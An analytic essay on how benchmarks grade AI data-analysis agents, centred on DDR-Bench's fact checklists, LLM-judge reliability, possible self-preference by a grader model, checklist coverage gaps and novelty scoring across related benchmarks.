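Liu and colleagues modelled their reliability tests on HealthBench. Its validation set contains 29,511 judgements about whether an answer meets a criterion, taken from 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians labelled each one, so researchers can compare a model's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698 against the physicians' labels, slightly above the 0.672 that physicians reached against their colleagues' labels.

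*JHealthBench-L* had two physicians label 911 items, then settled their disagreements to get final labels. The physicians agreed with each other at 0.756. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the final labels at 0.851, about as well as one physician (0.858) and less well than the other (0.898). Settling disagreements probably removes some of the noise in individual labels, which would explain why agreement with the final labels is higher.

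These results apply only partly to fact items. They show that language models can apply yes-or-no criteria about as consistently as doctors do, even when the criteria leave room for opinion. DDR-Bench's checker has an easier task because it compares findings with a stored answer, so its macro F1 of around 0.9 is unsurprising. That score doesn't make GPT-5 mini a better grader than Gemma-4-31B, since the two models did different tasks.

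DDR-Bench also doesn't report how well people agree with each other, which is the most useful part of HealthBench's validation. If two people would agree at 0.98 on whether a report supports "metastatic gastric adenocarcinoma", the checker's 0.90 leaves a lot of room for improvement. If they would agree at 0.91, the checker is about as good as it can get, and the remaining disagreement comes from the items. Liu and colleagues don't say how many verdicts they annotated either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 90%. Having two people independently label a few hundred verdicts would fill both gaps.

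### Does splitting up the grade help?

*HeurekaBench* is halfway between a judge and a checker. It tests agents on research questions in single-cell biology, such as how the signalling molecules around muscle cells change with age. Each question has a reference answer based on a published study. GPT-4o splits both the agent's answer and the reference into atomic facts, works out which facts are fully present, partly present or missing, and then rates the answer from 1 to 5. Only an answer that contains every reference fact and contradicts none of them gets a 5.

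The reference removes much of the judge's freedom to decide what a good answer contains, but the judge still has some discretion in choosing the rating. If an answer contains two of four facts completely and a third in part, GPT-4o has to decide whether that deserves a 3 or a 4. It also splits the reference into facts again on each run, so it might find four in one run and six in the next. A fixed checklist avoids both problems and shows which facts the agent missed.

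GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of other graders. Eleven biologists scored 25 answers, all from one agent, and GPT-4o was within one point of their median score on 24 of them. The rank correlation was 0.90, which is better evidence of agreement, because being within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, especially when 30 of this agent's 50 answers scored 2 or less in a typical run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as alternative judges, ranked the three best models in the same order as GPT-4o did. Most of the gain over an ordinary judge may come from having a reference, with a smaller gain from replacing the rating with fixed items.

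Checklists don't always help when there is no reference. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways for a range of everyday requests. Eight models graded answers with and without them, picking the better answer in 885 pairs and scoring 250 single answers from 1 to 5. The study also tested using a checklist only when a model's repeated grades of the same answer disagreed.

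For pairs of answers, using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models, and using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type. Selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations for single answers. No method of writing the checklists was consistently best.

This is weak evidence against fact checklists, because almost everything about the set-up is different. GPT-4o wrote the criteria from the request without knowing the right answer, the models still gave an overall verdict after going through the list, and success was measured by agreement with human opinions. For the single answers, those opinions were inconsistent, with correlations between annotators of only 0.35 on the easy questions and 0.52 on the hard ones, so a better grader can't show much improvement. Still, the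 study is a good reason not to assume that yes-or-no items make grading objective.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tests a method closer to fact items. The study, from the American policy research institute RAND, compares several ways of having a model reproduce expert scores. In the "single rubric" method, the model gets all the instructions and criteria in one prompt and returns a score. In the "list of items" method, it gives a yes or no on one required element per call, and a program adds up the results. The researchers tested both on BioTAQ, a set of 48 answers to specialist biology questions with up to 22 required elements each, and on TwistDNA, a set of 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA online. The table gives the average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so 0.12 means 1.2 points out of 10.

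| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology questions, the three smaller models did better with one element at a time and the two larger ones did better with a single rubric, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku's difference is large compared with the uncertainty. On the DNA logs, every model had lower error with the single rubric. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and suggest trying one element at a time for small models or long lists of criteria.

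Both methods in BioTAQ use the expert rubric's list of required elements and differ only in whether they ask for the elements together or separately, so the comparison gives no reason to drop the list of facts. For DDR-Bench, one call covering all seven or so of a patient's items might work as well as seven calls, and would cost less. It might also reduce self-preference slightly, since Pombal and colleagues found a little less of it when models graded all the criteria together. But seeing all the stored answers at once could also lead the checker to read one fact into a finding about another. GPT-5 mini is a small model, which favours separate calls, but it is also a reasoning model, and Dev and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

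On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235 when a model broke a broad rubric into weighted subcriteria. The subcriteria were the model's interpretations of a general instruction, and adding up several interpretations can take a grader further from what the experts meant. A fact correctly extracted from a patient's notes doesn't have this problem.

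### GPT-5 mini's several jobs

GPT-5 mini extracts the facts for DDR-Bench's checklists, checks findings against them, and uses the agents' insights to answer the GLOBEM survey questions. It is also one of the 22 models in the ranking. People reviewed the checklist items, which limits how much its fact extraction could distort them, but being both a grader and a ranked model gives GPT-5 mini two possible advantages.

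GPT-5 mini, as the checker, might grade its own findings more leniently, or those of the related models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It ranks seventh overall, 2.4 points ahead of MiniMax-M2, so a bonus like the one GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would be enough to explain its position. The published scores can't settle whether it received one. GPT-5 mini's per-turn insights scored higher than those of both larger models on hospital records and on filings, which could be a sign of bias. But its final reports scored between 4 and 8 points lower than theirs on the same data, and a general bias toward its own writing should have raised its scores on both insights and reports.

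A second checker from another developer would give much better evidence of whether GPT-5 mini favours its own findings. Suppose those findings score 35% when GPT-5 mini checks them and 30% when a Claude model does. If the scores of unrelated agents also fall by 3 points on average, GPT-5 mini's general leniency explains 3 of the 5 points, and only the other 2 suggest self-preference. A third checker would be useful too, because a Claude model might favour the Claude agents. *JHealthBench-L* has a less demanding rule that DDR-Bench could adopt. When the grader and a competing model come from the same developer, it also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

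GPT-5 mini may also have an advantage because it selected which sentences in a patient's notes or a company's report to turn into facts. If it tends to pick out the same sorts of things in a database as in a document, its findings will overlap with the checklist more than another model's would, even with a perfectly fair checker. To detect this, researchers would need to extract a second checklist from the same text with another model and see whether the ranking changes, since changing the checker wouldn't reveal it.

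Errors made during extraction can also go unnoticed later, because the checker treats the stored answer as true. *HeurekaBench* guarded against this more strictly than Liu and colleagues did. GPT-4o proposed ten findings from each of 22 papers, and people then ran code on the original data to try to reproduce each one. Only 41 of the roughly 220 findings passed. Many of the others may be true, since some failed because a model wrote faulty code or because more information was needed. Still, the low yield shows that reproducing a finding from data takes much more than agreeing that it sounds reasonable.

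### Who decides what matters

LLM judges also aren't very good at telling which ideas are valuable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the study kept only the labels in which the researchers had strong confidence. The paper estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have been hardly better than chance.

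Judging a proposal involves predicting how research will turn out, which is in some ways harder than judging a finding about existing data, so the percentages don't transfer to data analysis. But a judge that rates a report's "insightfulness" also has to decide what is worth knowing, and there is no strong reason to trust its judgment on that.

A checker never has to decide which finding is more interesting, such as a patient's stroke risk or her allergies. Whoever writes the checklist has to decide instead. Human experts are better placed to do this than current models, but the 77% figure suggests that they would also disagree fairly often, even after discussing the cases and setting aside the ones they were unsure about.

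In DDR-Bench, several parties share the decision. Doctors and companies chose what to write down, and GPT-5 mini chose what to extract from it. Domain experts then confirmed that an analyst could infer each fact from the tables, but not that the fact was worth finding. By Liu and colleagues' account, nobody was specifically assigned to rate importance.

Fixing the list in advance is still better than leaving the choice to a judge. Every agent that investigates the same patient faces the same items, and anyone who can see the list can object to an item, whereas a judge may apply a slightly different standard to each report without anyone knowing. But checking the items objectively doesn't make the choice of items objective. Hughes and Alexander's rubric takes away a point if a paper contains any word from a list that includes "crucial", "comprehensive" and "insight". A program could apply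 that rule perfectly, but the rule would still be a matter of taste. Similarly, a checker could always be right about whether a report mentions the shrimp allergy, even though the allergy might not be worth finding.

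## Valid insights that the checklist omits

The ten checklist items for American Electric Power cover regulation, the tax rulings that raised profit in 2024, and parts of the business. None covers debt, cash flow or dividends, although all three are standard entries in financial statements. An agent that found the company's debt was growing faster than its cash flow would get no credit, even though an investor might want to know this. Liu and colleagues accept that every list will have such gaps, and they tested whether the gaps distort their ranking of models.

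### Why no list is complete

Analysts can use a database to answer far more questions than anyone can write down. The 10-K database has 5,832 fields, which makes about 17 million pairs to compare. A company's checklist has eight or nine items on average. Most pairs would reveal nothing, but the sensible ones must still far outnumber the checklist items. The hospital tables have only 318 fields, or about 50,000 pairs, but an analyst can also follow a value over time or compare one patient with others.

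Gomm and colleagues point out that insights also build on one another. An agent can infer a high risk of stroke from several diagnoses, then consider whether the man should receive anticoagulants, then check whether he ever did. Each step is a new insight and there is no natural last one, so even a total such as "40 valid insights" is a simplification.

Different people find different insights useful. In an example from Gomm and colleagues, a public-health officer asks for the average level of nitrogen dioxide in each borough of a city to help plan traffic policy. The averages may be correct but misleading, because they reflect where the sensors are rather than where people are exposed. A checklist of borough averages would omit this problem, which is what the officer most needs to know. Having the officer write the checklist might not help, since people often can't put into words everything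 they want to know, or think part of it is too obvious to mention.

Benchmarks with explicit questions have a smaller version of this problem. Most of the questions in the same survey can be read in several ways, and the grading usually accepts only one. For example, "How did profitability change in 2024?" could be about net income, profit margin or return on equity. If the reference uses net income, a correct answer about return on equity won't match it. An agent given only a company's name can choose any reading of any question, so it has many more ways to be right without matching a checklist item.

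The checklist is also limited by the text its items come from. Doctors write notes to treat a patient and to inform colleagues. The ten items about the woman with cancer are mostly about her operations and diagnosis, and none is about her lab results or prescriptions, though the tables contain both. A note usually covers one admission, so it may not mention a pattern across 18 admissions. It also rarely compares the patient with thousands of others, which is easy to do in a database. The notes may therefore be least complete on the findings that a data analyst is best placed to add. Annual reports are slanted differently, because the companies that write them have reasons to emphasize some explanations for a bad year and leave out others.

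GLOBEM is an extreme case because every checklist item is about a change in a survey answer. In the run that Liu and colleagues print, the person's first phone use of the day moved from about 7:14 to 1:38 in the morning. A psychologist would probably want to know that. But no item is about behaviour itself, so the finding can earn credit only if it leads GPT-5 mini to guess correctly about the person's mood or social life.

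Competent analysts also get different results from the same data. In many-analysts studies, many independent teams analyze the same dataset to answer the same question. In a well-known example, teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They made different but mostly defensible choices about statistical models and which other factors to adjust for, and some found a clear effect where others didn't. A checklist based on one team's account would omit the other teams' results or even mark them as wrong. Open-ended analysis leaves more room for such differences because analysts also choose which questions to ask.

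AI agents also differ in where they look. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the available fields each agent read and how evenly it spread its queries over them. Qwen and Gemini models tended to read few fields, while GLM-4.6 varied a lot from one patient or company to the next. Runs that avoided the extremes had higher recall, especially on the hospital records, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models follow an implicit plan. That may be right, but an agent that spends its whole run on one part of the database could also score badly just because the checklist has few items there.

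InsightEval expanded InsightBench's list of 475 insights to 1,000 for the same small synthetic tables. Some of the 1,000 repeat each other, but the increase gives a rough idea of how much a first list can miss.

### A patient with forty insights

Suppose again that a patient's records hold 40 valid insights and the checklist contains 10 of them, so its coverage is 25%. Two agents investigate the patient.

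| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Listed insights found, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Unlisted insights found, out of 30 | 4 | 20 |
| All valid insights found, out of 40 | 12 | 25 |
| Checklist score | 80% | 50% |
| True recall | 30% | 62.5% |

Agent X wins by 30 points although agent Y found more than twice as much. If c is the coverage of the list, a is the share of listed insights that an agent finds, and b is the share of unlisted insights that it finds, then

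true recall = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The checklist score is a, so its error is

score − true recall = (1 − c) × (a − b)

The error is zero only if the list is complete or the agent finds listed and unlisted insights at the same rate. Agent X finds 80% of the listed insights and 13% of the unlisted ones, so its score is 50 percentage points too high. Agent Y finds 50% of the listed insights and 67% of the unlisted ones, so its score is 12.5 percentage points too low.

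Nobody knows b for a real patient. With a coverage of 25%, a score of 80% is compatible with a true recall of 20% to 95%, and a score of 50% with 12.5% to 87.5%. A lead on the checklist guarantees a higher true recall only if the coverage exceeds 1 / (1 + lead). For X's lead of 30 points, the list would have to cover 77% of all valid insights. Claude Sonnet 4.5's final reports on company filings scored 16.5 points higher than GPT-5.1's, which would require 86%. Eight or nine items are unlikely to cover that much of what someone could learn about a large company. DDR-Bench's ranking therefore depends on the assumption that agents which find more of the listed insights also tend to find more of the others.

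That assumption would be unnecessary if someone could list all 40 insights and draw 10 at random, because the score would then be an unbiased estimate of true recall. X has found 12 of the 40, so it would match 3 of the 10 items on average, and 8 or more only about once in 4,400 draws. A score based on one such list would typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and an average over 100 similar patients by about 1.3 points.

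The items in DDR-Bench are far from a random sample, because each step in their selection can favour insights that agents find easily. Models have probably read more about what companies usually discuss in their reports than about what they leave out, and an expert is more likely to approve an inference that is quick to see. Selection can also favour insights that agents struggle to find, as with the shrimp allergy. With 2,058 items, DDR-Bench can measure fairly precisely how well agents find the kinds of fact that get onto its lists. Whichever way the selection leans, adding another 2,000 items from the same sources wouldn't improve its measurement of how well agents find the rest.

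### Nuggets and unjudged documents

People who evaluate search engines faced this problem long before people who evaluate AI agents did. To measure a search engine's recall, they need to know every relevant document in a collection, but large collections have too many documents for anyone to read. The usual solution is pooling, in which several search systems run the same query and human assessors judge only the top results from each. The standard measures then treat every unjudged document as irrelevant.

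Suppose a new search engine returns ten documents. Assessors had judged four of them relevant and three irrelevant, and had never seen the other three. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the engine's measured precision is 40%, although its true precision could be as high as 70%. An engine that works differently from those that supplied the pool of judged documents will return more unjudged documents than a similar engine would, and may lose points for finding relevant documents that all the earlier systems missed.

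Evaluators of question-answering systems used a method even closer to a fact checklist. For open questions, such as who a person was, assessors listed short facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer might contain. They marked some as vital and the rest as acceptable, then looked for each nugget in the answers. The assessors drew on the systems' answers as well as their own research, so a fact they hadn't thought of could be included if a system found it. DDR-Bench's items come only from text that the agents never see. This prevents every ranked model except GPT-5 mini from influencing the list, which is an advantage, but it also means that no agent's discovery can be added.

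Researchers tested how much incomplete judgements matter by removing some judgements, or all documents that only one system had contributed, and scoring the systems again. Absolute scores, particularly recall, were unreliable because nobody knows how many relevant documents are missing. The ranking of the systems usually changed much less, though this held mainly for systems similar to those that had supplied the pool. The ranking was less reliable for small differences between systems or for a new kind of system.

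This is moderately reassuring for DDR-Bench. Its 22 models all use the same tools and similar prompts, so omissions may well affect their scores in similar ways, and large gaps between them probably reflect real differences. Comparing one of these models with a statistical program that searches for anomalies would be much riskier, because the two may find quite different things. The experience with search engines also doesn't justify treating a recall of 33% on hospital records as evidence that a model found a third of all the valid insights in them.

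### How DDR-Bench tests the leftovers

Liu and colleagues also compared models on insights outside the checklist. For each model and each case (a patient, company or person), they collected the per-turn insights that hadn't been used to evaluate any checklist item and called these "novel". GPT-5 mini then compared two models' novel insights on the same case and chose the more useful set or declared a tie. Liu and colleagues hid the models' names and randomly swapped the order of the two sets.

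The prompts give GPT-5 mini the role of a clinical evaluator, a financial analyst or a psychologist, depending on the database. For patients, it has to consider whether the insights help with diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, whether a clinician could act on them, and whether they reveal "meaningful patterns or connections". It also has to ignore length, fluency and the number of insights, and give a one-sentence reason before its choice. The example answer in all three prompts favours Model A, which could bias GPT-5 mini towards whichever set comes first, but the random swapping should spread that advantage evenly across the models.

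Liu and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because they consider absolute scores for novelty subjective and hard to define consistently. This concern is reasonable, since a judge needs a stable idea of what a 7 is to give an insight 7 out of 10 for novelty, but only needs to compare the two insights to choose between a finding about stroke risk and a count of hospital visits. Asking about usefulness also avoids rewarding an insight merely for being strange.

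To turn the choices into a ranking, Liu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength s, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the method predicts that A will beat C four times as often as it loses, or 80% of the time. A program finds the strengths that make the actual results most likely and sorts the models by them. The basic formula doesn't cover ties, so an analyst has to handle them separately, for example by counting a tie as half a win for each model.

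If GPT-5 mini compared every pair among the 22 models on all 291 cases, it made 67,221 choices. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by number of wins. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, because it then adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents.

The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by checklist accuracy on all three databases. The paper and the DDR-Bench project page both describe the differences as small, especially among the best models. Liu and colleagues call the correlation high but give no coefficient in the text. The coefficient matters because, among 22 models, a rank correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a typical difference of about two places between the rankings, and 0.80 to about four. Liu and colleagues conclude that the checklist captures "the dominant insight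 signal" and doesn't systematically undervalue models that focus on other things.

The cost of having people assess every output is certainly a problem, as the paper argues. If all 22 models had run for as many turns as Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, there would be about 120,000 turns to check. At one minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, and clinicians would have to do part of the checking.

Their other argument, that checking the leftover insights would introduce subjective bias, is weaker. People will disagree about whether an insight is useful, but they should disagree much less about whether it is true. To check the claim that heart failure appears in 15 admissions, an annotator only has to look at the query result. Checking a sample would also have been enough to estimate how many of the leftover insights are valid. The annotators who audited 1,850 insights for memorised facts could also have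 recorded which ones were false.

### A judge without the data

GPT-5 mini receives the two sets of leftovers but not the database, the queries or their results. It can judge whether an insight would be useful if true, but usually not whether the insight is true. The prompt nevertheless describes the leftovers as "potentially valuable" and contains no instruction to look for errors.

Some of the leftovers are probably false. The paper defines them as insights that weren't used to evaluate any item, but the prompts describe them as insights that weren't used to answer a question correctly, so the two definitions differ on insights that get a checklist item wrong. Suppose an agent writes that the woman's cancer began in her ovary, and the checker uses this insight as evidence that the agent contradicted the stored answer. The paper's definition excludes the insight from the leftovers, but the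 prompts' wording could include it, and GPT-5 mini might then prefer it for its diagnostic value.

The audit of memorised facts counted only correct facts, so it doesn't measure how common false claims are. But stronger models often claim more than the data support, for example about causes. "The patient's heart failure caused his kidney disease" sounds deeper than "both diagnoses appear in the same admissions", even if the tables support only the second. A judge looking for meaningful connections may well score the first higher. Models that overreach in this way also tend to have high recall, so false claims could bring the two rankings closer together.

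Some leftovers may also repeat facts on the checklist. If an agent reports the stomach cancer in turn 10 and mentions it again in turn 31, the checker may cite only the first insight, leaving the second among the "novel" ones. Correct insights that the checker rejected for lacking numbers could also end up among the leftovers. To the extent that this happens, the novelty test measures the same findings as the checklist, so the two will agree.

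One effect works in the opposite direction. The comparison excludes many of a high-recall model's best insights because they matched the checklist, so its remaining insights might look worse than those of a model that matched very little. If strong models still do better, that is some evidence that they find worthwhile insights beyond the listed facts. Determining which effect is larger would require reading a sample of the remaining insights.

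The judge is also instructed to ignore the number of insights, so the test could miss the case where a checklist is most misleading, when an agent finds many insights that aren't on the list. If agent X has 4 unlisted insights and agent Y has 20, and they are equally useful on average, a judge that follows the instruction should declare a tie. If X's are slightly better on average, it should choose X.

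GPT-5 mini may still be influenced by quantity. Liu and colleagues found no systematic relation between the number and length of the leftover insights and the differences between the two rankings, but quantity could still affect both rankings. Stronger models generally explored for more turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 wrote many insights with few empty turns. If longer runs improve a model's place in both rankings, the difference between its places stays small and shows no relation to quantity.

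### General ability and the two rankings

A model that writes good queries, notices patterns and explains them clearly will probably do well on any test of data analysis. So the novelty ranking could agree with the checklist ranking even if the checklist covered only a tiny, unrepresentative part of the valid insights in the data.

DDR-Bench's own scores show how strong this effect is. They allow a comparison between rankings on different databases, where the checklists have no facts in common. With n models and a difference of d places between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

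ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For all 22 models' per-turn insights, averaged over entities, the published scores give these values:

| Databases compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV and 10-K | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-IV and GLOBEM | 0.85 |
| 10-K and GLOBEM | 0.80 |

So a checklist about hospital patients predicts quite well which models will do best on company filings, even though it doesn't cover insights about American Electric Power. Similarly, one would expect general ability alone to produce a high correlation between listed and leftover insights about the same patients. To support the claim that the checklist captures the dominant insights, that correlation would have to be clearly higher than the ones between databases, and checking this requires the missing coefficients.

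The wide range of models also makes it easier for the rankings to agree, since almost any sensible test would put Claude Sonnet 4.5 above the weakest models. The rank correlation between MIMIC-IV and 10-K falls from 0.86 for the full set to 0.40 for the eight models with the highest overall scores. Most of the disagreement comes from GLM-4.6, which ranks second of the eight on 10-K and last on MIMIC-IV. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that much of the original correlation came from the gap between strong and weak models.

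The close agreement that Liu and colleagues report among the best models is therefore the more interesting part of their result, because general ability separates those models less clearly and agreement is less likely to be accidental. It would be good evidence that an agent's success on listed facts carries over to unlisted ones, provided that the unlisted claims are mostly true and don't repeat listed facts.

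Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how much the checklist omits. Strengths in the Bradley–Terry model only have meaning relative to each other, since multiplying them all by ten leaves every probability unchanged. The ranking could be the same whether each model had two useful insights per patient left off the checklist or two hundred, whether the leftover insights as a whole were excellent or mediocre, and whether the checklist's coverage was 80% or 8%.

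Agreement between rankings of models is also weak evidence that the score of a single report is accurate. Suppose two agents both behave like X on half of the patients and like Y on the other half. Each scores 65% on average and finds 46% of all valid insights, so the checklist correctly ranks them as equal. But a doctor who uses the scores to choose between two reports by the same agent will pick one that scores 80% and contains 12 valid insights over one that scores 50% and contains 25.

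## Ways to credit insights outside the list

Liu and colleagues could fill one gap in DDR-Bench by adding a checklist item about American Electric Power's debt. Other benchmarks give credit for findings nobody anticipated by having language models judge them, grading the evidence behind them, or using data where the truth is known in advance.

### Longer lists

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta (2026) look for items missing from the checklist before grading any answers. Their paper, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describes GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 everyday questions about photos, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is (jollof rice), what goes into it and how to make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researches the question on the web and drafts a list of what a complete answer should contain. It then reopens every source, flags lists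 that look only partly covered, and researches the question again from scratch. The new list keeps everything in the draft that held up.

A second round changed little, so Chen and colleagues settled on one. That shows Gemini had stopped finding new things, though there may have been more to find. A small in-house team then revised the lists because a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on Gemini's drafts.

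GAMUT also handles open-ended sets better than a plain checklist does. If seven dishes would be good answers, one important check requires at least two of them, and seven less important checks each give extra credit for one dish. DDR-Bench could similarly require at least two of several trends in a company's balance sheet, so that an agent wouldn't lose much by reporting a trend in debt instead of one in dividends. But a good dish outside those seven doesn't affect the score. Gemini can search for missing dishes because people have already written about them, but no web page lists the insights in one patient's records, so finding the missing ones requires analysing the data.

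In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use much longer checklists to test agents that write research reports, with 44,102 criteria for 144 cases, or about 306 per case. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow links for three steps, which gives a tree of about 1,500 articles. Each case uses ten of the tree's fifty main branches. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a research request for those branches and turns every link into a criterion that the report must cover the relationship between the two articles. The agent sees only the request.

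A long list of criteria can still be a mediocre measure if every item counts the same. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and the share of criteria satisfied had an average rank correlation of only 0.60 with their overall ratings. Huang and colleagues' score reached 0.83. It combines breadth, which weights the ten branches equally, with depth, which gives more credit to well-developed chains of related facts and less to a fact when the link leading to it is missing.

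It also matters who writes the list. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with another model, Kimi K2.6, and ran four agents on them again. All four scores fell by 12 to 18 points. Claude Opus 5 stayed first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are few, and the requests changed along with the criteria, so it's hard to say how much the criteria alone contributed. Still, the drop is larger than most of the differences between the agents, so the choice of criteria evidently matters even with three hundred per case.

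### Choosing what goes on the list

A model can easily propose hundreds of items, but picking the right ones seems to be harder. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to reproduce the criteria that senior practitioners had written for due-diligence work, such as a memo on whether to sign with a vendor. GPT-5.6 Sol read the documents freely, went through the contracts clause by clause, followed names from one document to another, and checked where each stated fact ought to appear. It also revised its own criteria to restore details that it had dropped.

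On four test tasks, this produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which covered 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria on average. Karkehabadi and colleagues then ranked the candidates without looking at the practitioners' lists and kept the top 60, about as many as a practitioner had written. These covered only 34.9% of the criteria. A selector given the practitioners' lists reached the full 87.6% with 60 candidates or fewer.

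The ranking is partly why some insights are missing from the list. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so the top 60 could fill up with rewordings of the same few requirements, while a requirement that GPT-5.6 Sol generated only once ranked low. Penalising overlap with items already chosen would probably work better.

The 53-point gap also overstates the problem somewhat, because it treats the practitioner's list as the right answer, and some of the top 60 might be sound criteria that the practitioner left out. The same model generated the criteria and decided which ones matched, without any human check, and there were only four test tasks. The practical lesson for DDR-Bench still holds. Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points of recall, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5.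 GPT-5 mini would probably find more facts by going through a patient's notes once by admission and once by medication than by writing a longer list in a single pass.

Two separately made lists can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists do this with animals that they catch twice. If one list has *a* items, the other has *b*, and they share *m*, then

estimated total = a × b / m

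Karkehabadi and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. On two tasks, a single call to the model covered 82.9% of the practitioners' criteria, the full search covered 89.5%, and the two together covered 93.4%, which means both covered 79.0%. The formula puts the total at 0.829 × 0.895 / 0.790, or 93.9%. By that estimate the two lists together missed about 0.5% of the criteria, but they actually missed 6.6%. The formula assumes that the lists miss things independently, and two lists by the same model don't, so a doctor's list and a model's list would be a better pair.

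For *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) collected a variety of approaches by having 11 trained analysts work independently on research questions such as the one about footballers and red cards. GPT-4 proposed further options, and the analysts reviewed its suggestions and each other's. Over 12 datasets, this produced 536 justified decisions about which variables matter, how to prepare the data and which statistical model to fit. For example, an analyst who wants to account for a player's build can combine height and weight into a body mass index. An agent gets credit for matching any of the accepted decisions, even if its code looks quite different.

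The analysts agreed with 75% to 80% of each other's decisions, depending on the type of decision, but with only 27% of GPT-4's data transformations and 13% of its variables. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one would surely do better, but this result is a reason not to fill a list with model suggestions that nobody has reviewed.

BLADE allows for differences between competent analysts more than most benchmarks do, but it collects their decisions about method, not their conclusions. Gu and colleagues left out the interpretation of results because it is hard to separate from an analyst's subjective view of the problem. An agent could therefore choose excellent methods, misread its own output and lose no points. The approach also takes a lot of analysts' time. Using eleven analysts for 12 datasets is feasible, but DDR-Bench covers 291 patients, companies and people, with no single research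 question for any of them.

### A separate score for novelty

In InsightEval, Zhu and colleagues give unlisted insights a second chance. They first compare each of the agent's insights with the reference list, as they do for precision, and accept those with a similarity rating above 5. Three language models then look at the rejected ones, and an insight counts as novel if at least two of the three judge it correct. The score is

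novelty = (M + C) / (M + N)

where M is the number of insights that matched the list, N is the number that didn't, and C is how many of those N the models accepted. If an agent makes 20 claims, 4 match the list and the models accept 10 of the other 16, its novelty is 14/20, or 70%.

The name is misleading because matched insights count as much as new ones. An agent with 15 matches out of 20 and no new insights would score 75% and beat the agent with ten. The formula is a more generous version of precision. C alone, or C divided by the number of claims, would come closer to measuring novelty.

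Zhu and colleagues also calculate the score without C to show how much the second chance adds. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 76.2%. The largest relative gain was 13.3%, for an agent running on DeepSeek-V3, so even for that agent the models accepted only about 13 new insights for every 100 that matched the list. The agents could have found little else, or the models could have been too strict.

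The three models vote on whether an insight is valid using only the goal, earlier insights and a description of the table, which may include basic statistics. Their vote therefore mostly reflects how plausible the insight is. This information might let them reject a claim about a department column that doesn't exist, but checking whether repair times rose fastest in the teams with the most staff on leave requires a calculation on the data itself.

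Voting reduces careless mistakes but doesn't make up for missing evidence. If three models each wrongly accept a false claim with probability q, and they err independently, the majority accepts it with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is about 10% for q = 20%. But models that can't see the data will tend to accept the same plausible false claims. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model. DDR-Bench's novelty test has the same weakness. Letting the models query the table would help both benchmarks more than adding voters.

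### Grading the evidence for each claim

A grader can credit a claim that isn't on the list by scoring how well the agent supported it. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the data from 40 published studies in ten fields, with a neutral research goal and no hint of the original findings. A language model then scores every claim in the agent's report on 29 items, grouped into six dimensions, and gives each item full, half or no credit.

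| Dimension | Points | Items | What one of the items asks | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence auditability | 45 | 8 | Does every key number trace back to a result? | 78–81% |
| Robustness | 15 | 5 | Does the conclusion survive changes to the sample? | 9–14% |
| Control testing | 15 | 5 | Does the method find nothing where there is no signal? | 11–16% |
| Cross-dataset generalization | 10 | 4 | Did the agent run the same analysis on new data? | 0–0.4% |
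| Novelty | 10 | 2 | Does the claim add to the earlier literature? | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 5 | What observation would overturn the claim? | 29–33% |

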